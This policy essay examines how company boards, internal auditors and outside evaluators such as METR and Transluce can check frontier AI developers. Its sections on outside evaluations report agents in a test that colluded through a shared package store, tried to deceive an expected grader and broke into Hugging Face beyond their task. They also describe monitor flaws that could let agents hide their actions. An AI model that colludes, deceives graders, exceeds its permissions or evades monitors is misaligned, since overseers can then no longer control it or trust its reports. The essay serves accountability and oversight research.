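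Schuett also suggests that internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her. She could take her concern to the auditors, who don't answer to the research lead, without sending dangerous information outside the company. Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical job for internal audit. The arrangement would only work if the engineer believed the auditors could protect her.

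Schuett acknowledges that executives and researchers may find the auditors annoying, or oppose them for fear of having flaws exposed. He also notes that few candidates know both AI and auditing, and that an audit could delay a release by weeks or months if it shows that the company has to repeat its risk assessment. He wants outside auditors as well, to guard against capture by senior management.

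His article leaves open how a developer would set up such a team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible scope of an audit into the model itself, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), and the governance that decides what the company does with it. Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, cause the most friction and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and stay relevant for longer, but they can miss what is happening in the systems themselves. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known security flaws unpatched.

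Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is a head of audit who is a company employee and brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. Employees can see sensitive material without sending it elsewhere and can follow up problems over time, but outsiders may accuse them of "marking one's own homework". A fully external team would look more independent, but it would know less about the company's systems, and its firm might want to sell the company consulting services. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British bank, moved from fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 to a largely in-house team by 2024.

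An ordinary audit team, even with better engineers, would be too slow to do the board staff's job. Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year. Quarterly audits would be more current but would take up a lot of the safety teams' time. Even the quick, unscheduled reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks, while Anthropic recently released a model every four weeks on average. A developer could sensibly have both, with auditors checking slower-changing matters such as security and decision rights, and the board staff checking each important model.

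The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risk. They can choose how to staff that work, so either function could contribute to it.

### Appointing and dismissing the head

The board's safety committee should choose the head of the staff after its own search. Management can comment on a candidate's technical ability but shouldn't draw up the shortlist, because the committee could then choose only from management's candidates. With a single term of about five years, the head would never have to please anyone to get reappointed. (The periods suggested here and below are judgements, and a board could reasonably choose others.) The head should then hire the analysts and set their pay, so that no executive can reward an analyst for being lenient.

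Only the committee should be able to dismiss the head of the staff, by a recorded vote and with written reasons. She should see the charge and be able to answer it in front of the full board. If management accuses her or one of her analysts of mishandling information, a lawyer chosen by the committee should investigate. Otherwise, the executives whose work the staff checks could decide whether there was a breach.

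The company's security team still needs to be able to act quickly if it sees someone copying model weights. It could suspend an analyst's account at once, provided that the committee's chair reviews the evidence within a day. A colleague should take over the analyst's part of the check in the meantime. Management would then gain much less from a false alarm in the last week of a review.

### Setting the budget

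If the finance department sets the staff's budget, it can punish them months after an unwelcome memo with a company-wide hiring freeze that looks neutral. The committee should guarantee the staff's salaries for three years at a time, and only the committee should be able to cut them. The committee should also have money for its own lawyers, since the company's lawyers normally take instructions from management.

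The newest models keep getting more expensive to run, so a fixed compute budget would pay for fewer tests each year. The committee should therefore guarantee the staff a set number of test runs and let the cost vary. Since a unit that nobody can cut has little reason to avoid waste, management can fairly ask the staff to justify that number, and the staff should report its spending to the whole board every year.

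### Shares, bonuses and later jobs

Suppose an analyst holds $3 million of company shares and expects a delayed launch to reduce their value by 2%. Recommending a delay would cost her $60,000. The staff should therefore hold no shares or options in the company and get no bonus linked to revenue or release dates. Shares in a competitor are also a problem because staff who own them might profit from a delay.

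A ban on owning shares in AI developers will put off some good candidates, many of whom already own some. If the company is private, they may be able to sell only on certain dates. An analyst who is waiting to sell could build tools and write tests, but shouldn't work on a release decision. A blind trust wouldn't solve this, since she would still know what was in it. The board also shouldn't pay a bonus for each problem found, because that would encourage false alarms. Cash salaries close to what evaluators earn elsewhere are simpler.

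An analyst who owns no stake in the company can still have a conflict of interest if she hopes to join its product team next year. The company should agree not to give board staff a management or research job for two years after they leave the board staff. It probably couldn't stop them from joining a rival, because California law voids most non-compete agreements, but a rival has no reason to reward an analyst for evaluating someone else's model leniently. The two-year rule makes the job less attractive in a small unit with few promotions, so experienced analysts need substantial pay rises without becoming managers.

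Hiring from the developer into the board staff needs a different rule. People from the developer's evaluation team know its weaknesses, and excluding them would leave too few candidates. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors who come from technical or safety teams may end up checking controls they recently helped to design, and point to cooling-off periods as a safeguard. A former member of the evaluation team could join the board staff at once but not check her old tests for a year. During that year, she could explain them to the colleagues who check them.

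### Settling disputes about access

Directors can see from the log of refused requests described earlier that a dispute exists, but someone has to settle it while the review is still under way. The committee's chair should decide within one working day of receiving the complaint. If management gives no written reason within two working days of the original request, the staff should get what it asked for, except for copies of the weights or employees' private data. Without this default, management could win most disputes by replying slowly.

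Legal power alone doesn't guarantee prompt answers. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena but says the company still hasn't answered its detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The directors have a faster remedy than a prosecutor because they can postpone the release until the records arrive.

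The chair may be unable to tell whether a security objection is real, so the committee should appoint an outside security expert to advise on these disputes. It should do this at the start of each year, so that nobody can choose an expert to suit a particular dispute. The chair should sometimes rule against the staff, for example if an analyst wants to test live monitoring on launch day.

### When the directors ignore a warning

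The head of the staff should be able to escalate a serious warning from the committee to the full board. If the directors still approve the release, they should vote on the record and write down why they disagree. In most cases the staff should not take the matter further, because directors are entitled to accept a risk that an analyst would not, and a staff that leaks whenever it is overruled will soon lose its access.

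The board should list in advance the few situations that justify going outside the company, such as a release without the safeguards that the company's own policy requires, or a system card containing a claim the directors know to be false. At OpenAI, the obvious people to tell would be the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who attached safety conditions to its restructuring. The head of the staff would tell them which condition the company may have broken and what evidence exists, but leave out dangerous technical details. The vaccine trial's monitoring board did something similar when it contacted government agencies.

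SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, already offers some protection. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing the most serious risks if they report its activities to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that those activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A board's analysts would very likely qualify. But an employee who invokes the law may have to argue in court that her belief was reasonable, after she has lost her job. A list, signed by the board, of when she may report outside the company would give her firmer protection, and she would also know when she may not.

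### Whether the staff can be more independent than the board

Every rule above works only if the directors want to enforce it. If they owe their seats to the chief executive or fear a conflict with him, they can appoint a timid head of the staff and never overrule a refusal. OpenAI's directors had good reason to fear such a conflict after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and, as Schuett recounts, some members then had to resign after internal criticism and a public outcry. The Foundation's directors can also sit on the corporation's board, and because the Foundation is now a defendant in California's suit, they have a legal reason to be uneasy about damaging findings being put in writing. A staff loyal to such a board would seem to add only cost and a false appearance of scrutiny.

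This objection holds for a board that doesn't want to know the truth, but directors who do want it can also fail because they can't get it. Kolter described repeated requests for more data, which suggests that the SSC's members were at least willing to ask. A staff would help such directors a great deal, because they already have the power to delay a release but lack an independent assessment of whether they should.

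A staff also makes it harder for reluctant directors to do nothing. Without one, they can say afterwards that management never told them. Once they have read a staff memo reporting that a model took over a test network, they have to explain why they approved the model. Delaware's courts have made ignorance a weaker defence. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria, and the shareholder alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. Directors who refuse to set up any reporting on a company's most critical risk may therefore face as much legal trouble as those who ignore a report.

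Determined directors could get around this too. They could ask for oral briefings only, or have lawyers direct the staff's work, hoping to keep it out of court. The staff's written memo and the recorded vote should be compulsory, so that directors could avoid them only by openly abolishing a rule.

A board can also give up some control over the staff. Anthropic's board could agree not to dismiss the head of the staff without approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The OpenAI Foundation could promise to send both attorneys general its reasons within a week of dismissing her. Directors could still disregard her advice under either arrangement, but would find it harder to replace her with someone who gave them the advice they wanted.

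## What outside evaluators have been able to check

METR began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center. Its early work with developers was informal and confidential, and METR says it lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

Most outside evaluators have tested models only through an external interface, usually shortly before release. In 2026 a few worked inside AI companies, and their reports are the best available evidence of what outside evaluators can find there and what obstacles they face.

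### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

Three people worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, worked as a METR contractor. Wijk and colleagues agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and started that evening, planning to stay two days. After they asked how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back for 5 and 6 August, and again for 15 and 16 August to study a more complete dataset.

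The extra visits gave the team many more transcripts. At first it had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That is a sensible way to reconstruct a break-in, but it would tend to miss agents that had helped prepare it. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for the address of the message board the agents had used and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had.

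The investigators then tested whether the new set of transcripts was complete. They picked 100 posts at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. A board staff could check management's transcripts in the same way if it had a separate record to compare them with.

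ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, asks an agent to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some, usually ones with impossible tasks, discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

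Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit it right away because they expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive this grader, but OpenAI had not set one up, and an agent that simply submitted the flag would apparently have passed. Directors who received only the ExploitGym scores could not have distinguished cheating from a successful attack.

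The agents broke into Hugging Face as part of this effort, hoping to find records that would show how the scoring worked. The transcripts suggest that getting the test answers was a lesser motive. Without the transcripts, an outsider would probably have assumed it was the main one, because the site hosts test data. Roughly 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% quickly joined the attack, although their reasoning showed that they knew it was outside their task. Some agents also ran experiments to help the others, at the risk of ruining their own chance of passing. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this behaviour.

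### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The team could not investigate either. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its planned fixes.

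The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they couldn't run the unreleased model behind almost all the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had to ask OpenAI for data from its infrastructure and couldn't look at it directly.

A director deciding whether to let similar agents run again would want to know how training produced this behaviour and whether the fixes would work. Both questions were out of scope. The day before the work began, METR had published a list of what an investigation should cover, including tracing the behaviour to particular training runs. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

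OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others.

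OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They disclose that they knew a report like theirs could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but evaluators who need an invitation have a reason to avoid offending the developer, even when they are unpaid.

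### Tests of the monitoring software

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Between 21 July and 11 August, their two researchers could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building.

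The outside evaluators found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions. An analyst who read an accurate description of the monitoring software would probably have missed these problems, because finding them required attacking the system.

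OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The agreement did not allow the evaluators to disclose the redactions independently, so readers of the summary can't judge how much is missing. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. An analyst who still had access a month later could check them by repeating the attacks.

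In METR's earlier exercise at Anthropic, held in March, at least one fix came faster. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some agents unmonitored. They also note that METR's public account describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic were to refuse to fix something.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also answered a detailed questionnaire about how they use and monitor AI internally. METR sent each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report without needing their approval, but it left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

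This exercise was not tied to any release, so it could cover models that the companies used only internally. It also allowed METR to compare developers. METR found, for example, that some track their internal use of computing power more thoroughly than others, which matters because an agent could use untracked computers to keep running unnoticed.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers have, depending on the evaluation, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

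The terms differ a great deal, and some remain unclear.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Model internals during training |
| Size and length | Six people, four months | Unclear | Six weeks | Unclear |
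| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts, safety cases | Model internals |
| Pay from OpenAI | Unclear | None, under METR's standing policy | None, but OpenAI covers compute | Unclear |
| OpenAI approves the staff | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
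| Interviews | Freely with pre-approved employees only | Unclear | Not in the published terms | Unclear |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear |
| Publication | Two reports | Unclear | One report, without results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |

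Apollo will assess four claims that together resemble a safety case. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on the blog thezvi, quotes them: training did not incentivise subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The last claim supports the others, because a clean record of internal use would be much less reassuring if a model could plan sabotage without showing it in its reasoning.

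Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. But it can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. If there were no logs and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule should keep rumours out of the report, but it also restricts interviews most where they are most useful, for facts that nobody wrote down.

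METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. In reinforcement learning, software rewards a model for certain answers or actions, so a badly designed reward can teach the model to cheat. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it and can run new experiments. This is close to an investigation of training, which is the deepest kind of check. It might also help with a problem METR raised about GPT-5.6 Sol, that a later model might misbehave less often in tests only because it had learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed to another test of the company's monitoring.

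Goodfire's work is different because OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire may well help make the models safer, but directors should not count it as a check on management.

### Transluce's direct line to the Safety and Security Committee

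Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the arrangement most useful to OpenAI's directors. Transluce will give the board's Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce can take the dispute beyond its contact at the company to OpenAI's executives and the committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

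The unredacted report matters because the public version will leave out a lot. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about such models. OpenAI can also ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce may disclose that a restriction meaningfully affected its conclusions. The SSC's members will be able to read the missing parts, so they will have an account of OpenAI's alignment evaluations that outsiders wrote and management did not edit. Providing such an account would be much of a board staff's job.

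Transluce's findings cover only one part of OpenAI's safety work, and someone still has to read them critically. The committee has no known staff to compare them with management's briefing or check whether OpenAI fixed the problems, although Christiano could do some of this himself.

Disputes over access may be slow to resolve. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the contact, executives and the committee each took a week to review a refusal, half of the six weeks would be gone. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The directors could ask to see this information every week during the work instead of waiting for the final report.

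OpenAI must review and approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out a critic. The SSC could more easily notice this if OpenAI had to tell it why each person was rejected.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". It intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but the two sides have not settled the details.

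### The dispute over employee-like access

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Many safety researchers think the pilots fall far short of that promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

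Apollo's assessors can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts them, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who is not on the list and has a concern about management would therefore have to let management know that he wanted to talk. Few people are likely to try after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom say it cited their contact with outside evaluators.

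OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

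The lack of standards is a fair reason to start cautiously, and there are good reasons not to open every Slack channel to outsiders. But the lack of standards explains the approved list less well, because Anthropic had agreed to something much more open a month earlier. Mowshowitz is glad the pilots are happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. But he notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, without mentioning Altman's promise. He takes this as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from the promise, and hopes he is wrong.

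### METR at Anthropic

Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that they have office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR planned to fund its own participation, and it is unclear whether Anthropic had to approve the six people.

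Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists customer data, legally privileged conversations and the architecture of the models as exceptions to the evaluators' access. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work with its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share them after an internal review when they really matter. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from its researchers on other Anthropic projects.

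METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. Anthropic may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. This is a clear improvement on the summer exercise at OpenAI, where the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions.

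Anthropic does not give every evaluator these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Organisations at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is at the top level. A director who hears that "independent evaluators" reviewed a model should therefore ask which level they were on, since Anthropic may have allowed a lowest-level review to be published only because it was reassuring.

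METR's team of six may also be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that with employee-level access, the team will face an employee-level volume of documents and spend most of its time trying to keep up. Krell works for a company that sells security services, but the estimates for a board staff support his point, since re-running the critical tests for every release would take about 25 people. Six people can examine some practices closely, but directors need to know which ones they have not examined.

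Critics have also questioned METR's independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Social ties are harder to rule out in such a small field, and METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is better evidence of its independence than its funding policy.

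### Accenture's Faculty

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture raises a more obvious conflict of interest. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and try to defeat their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's promise of access "comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators watch models during training and speak directly to staff. Many details were still undecided in September, and the rules on redaction and staff approval remain unclear.

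Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's. According to a largely promotional article on the website AI CERTs, Accenture has set up a business group for its partnership with Anthropic and committed to a training programme costing at least $100 million. If Faculty reported that a new Claude model was unsafe to release, that finding could hurt its client and its parent company's sales.

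Anthropic presents Accenture's experience as an advantage because the firm's consultants know how companies use AI in practice. That experience could help Faculty design realistic tests. But according to Clubic, Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no financial or operational dependence on it. Faculty does not appear to meet that requirement. Directors could still use Faculty's results when the evidence is easy to check, such as a recorded attack that defeats a safeguard, but they should be more cautious about a general judgement that a model is safe.

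### Minimum conditions for independence

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about embedded evaluators. They wrote that evaluators should not belong to or answer to frontier AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Faculty appears not to meet the condition about other business.

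The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues cite the Forum for similar requirements. An evaluator should have the final say over what its report contains. It should disclose any conflicts of interest and limit their effects, and it should have no major business with the developer. Its pay should not depend on what it finds. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI, so readers can see where those conditions fell short.

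Editorial control is probably the hardest condition for developers to accept. SecureBio doesn't fully have it at Anthropic if it needs permission to publish. Transluce controls its own text, but it can't publish anything about OpenAI's internal-only models. METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to full control, because Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information and METR can object in public.

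These conditions protect an evaluator from pressure, but they don't ensure that it sees enough evidence. An organisation with no conflicts of interest and complete editorial control could publish an honest report based only on 20 transcripts that the developer chose.

### How long to stay, what to publish and whom to tell

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, because developers change their models and safeguards so often that the findings from a single visit go out of date. They point to American nuclear plants, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors, and to banks with more than $500 billion in assets, where examiners are always on site. A fixed period can also be too short. In the Hugging Face investigation, the team planned for two days, needed six, and got the extra time only because OpenAI offered it.

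A permanent team costs more and may grow too friendly with the people it checks. Charnock et al. suggest that the team's colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review its findings. Where a continuous presence isn't feasible yet, they would accept regular reviews that end when the evaluators have answered their questions, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes. They are wary of one-off visits at a developer's discretion, because a developer may invite evaluators mainly when it expects good results.

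Under the proposal, evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Each report would cover the scope, the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not carried out. The developer could correct mistakes and remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because it dislikes them. The evaluators would disclose whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then respond publicly, stating which recommendations it accepts, when it will act on them and why it rejects the rest.

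Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. The clause might persuade a reluctant developer to let evaluators in, but it would also let the developer withhold the most important findings. Charnock and colleagues do not include it in their recommendations.

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report serious findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, who would have to oversee the company's response. If the problem is especially serious or remains unresolved, it should go to the board or another oversight body, such as the SSC or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They say it could go to a government agency in exceptional cases, but accept that companies may refuse to volunteer on those terms. They also want individual evaluators protected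 from retaliation if they report wrongdoing to the authorities.

Transluce already has a way to reach an oversight body. It is unclear whether METR has an agreed way to reach Anthropic's board or the Trust. METR could publish a warning, but some warnings contain details that are too dangerous to publish, and directors would want to hear a warning before the press does.

The proposal doesn't specify how serious a problem must be before it goes to the board. If the threshold is too low, directors will get dozens of minor complaints, and if it is too high, they may hear nothing until after the release. A workable rule would be to tell them whenever a finding contradicts a claim that a release depends on, or a refused request leaves such a claim unchecked. The evaluators should decide whether either has happened, because management would otherwise control what reaches the board.

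### Results published by late November 2026

The detailed report on the Hugging Face attack came out on 26 August. On 26 March, METR published its account of the Anthropic test of internal monitoring. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published the summary of the OpenAI test.

METR has also published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, not all of them favourable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support this claim. METR had seen non-public material from the company and still published its disagreement.

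METR's *Updates* lists two more reviews of sections in Anthropic's August risk report, one from 20 October and one from 5 November. Both appeared after the six METR employees had moved in, but it isn't clear whether either review draws on the new access.

OpenAI's November pilots are too recent to have produced reports. Apollo's project lasts four months. Transluce starts in early December and can't finish before mid-January. Its findings about OpenAI's internal-only models will go to the company and the SSC but not to the public.

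## Choosing between board staff, outside evaluators and government testers

Directors who want a second opinion on management's test results could ask their own staff, an outside evaluator such as METR, or a government body such as the UK's AISI or America's CAISI. Each can find problems the others would probably miss.

### How the three compare

The table's board staff column describes a hypothetical staff of about 25 people, with pay and a budget that management can't change. No developer is known to have such a staff, so the column contains judgements about how it would work. The other columns describe outside evaluators and government agencies as they were in December 2026.

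| | Board staff | Outside evaluators | Government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous knowledge of the company | Strong. Analysts see records and employees all year | Mixed. METR has six people inside Anthropic, but most evaluators see only a model | Weak. Testers see the models a developer sends and little of how it works |
| Speed before a release | Strong. Analysts can write tests before the final checkpoint exists | Weak. Developers often give 10 to 14 days' notice | Mixed. Some developers share early versions, but the launch date limits testers too |
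| Specialist depth | Mixed. Two or three people in each field | Strong but narrow. SecureBio covers biology, and Apollo Research covers deception | Strong. AISI has over 100 technical staff, and NNSA has nuclear weapons experts |
| Comparison across developers | Weak. Analysts see one company | Strong. METR has tested internal models at four | Strong. Five developers have agreed to share models with CAISI |
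| Access to classified material | Weak. Clearances take months, and an agency may see no need to share | Weak, for the same reasons | Strong. Some testers already hold clearances |
| Freedom to publish | Weak. Analysts write for the directors | Mixed. It depends on the contract | Mixed. AISI publishes a lot, but most agencies publish little |
| Independence from the developer's money and goodwill | Mixed. The company pays, but management can't cut pay or access | Mixed. Some take no fees, but all need access | Mixed. The developer doesn't pay, but it can decline to take part |

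The biggest problem for outside evaluators is lack of time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this is because the companies have "all the bargaining power". If an evaluator turns down a bad schedule, the company can go ahead with the release without that evaluator's review. A board staff is in a better position because it reports to people who can postpone the release.

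American government testers also depend on developers' cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but participation is voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that those three companies agreed to give CAISI early versions of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, so CAISI can compare five developers. However, the government has not made its framework public (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026), so a director who hears that a model went through federal review can't look up what the review covered.

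Evaluators can have a reason to please a developer even if they take no fees. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. Board analysts would keep their access even if management disliked their findings. But they would see only one company, so they might mistake a weak evaluation harness for standard practice.

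For a release decision, timing and knowledge of the company matter most, and a board staff is strongest on both. But it would do little to reassure the public, because the company pays it and it doesn't publish. If a board could have only one of the three, it should probably choose an outside evaluator on terms like METR's at Anthropic. The evaluator already has trained people, and it can warn the public if the directors ignore it. The directors would still need someone to read its reports closely and check that management acts on them.

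### The case for external audit

Brundage and colleagues make a detailed case for outside checks. They define "frontier AI auditing" as independent third parties verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and comparing its practices with relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. They argue that the public can't judge a developer from what it publishes, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and require expertise to interpret. People also have good reason to distrust a company's assessment of itself. Financial auditors deal with the same problem by examining private records and publishing a conclusion that others can rely on.

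The paper argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still be misleading. An auditor might approve the main product without seeing an internal research model that has wider permissions. The company might give the product a new tool a week after the audit. Safeguards that work separately might fail in combination, or the model weights might be easy to steal even though the public service is secure. A board staff could help with the unseen model and the new tool, because it would remain after the auditors left.

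Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of assurance AALs (AI Assurance Levels). They stress that the costs are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors can use | What they could catch | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, chain of thought, a few internal documents, the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practices that differ from the documents |
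| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, compute records, safety cases, interviews across the company | Careless practices and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
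| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It estimated that AAL-2 would be possible by early to mid-2026, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, well short of the few weeks that even AAL-1 typically takes. METR's team at Anthropic is probably closest to AAL-2, because its access is broad but not complete.

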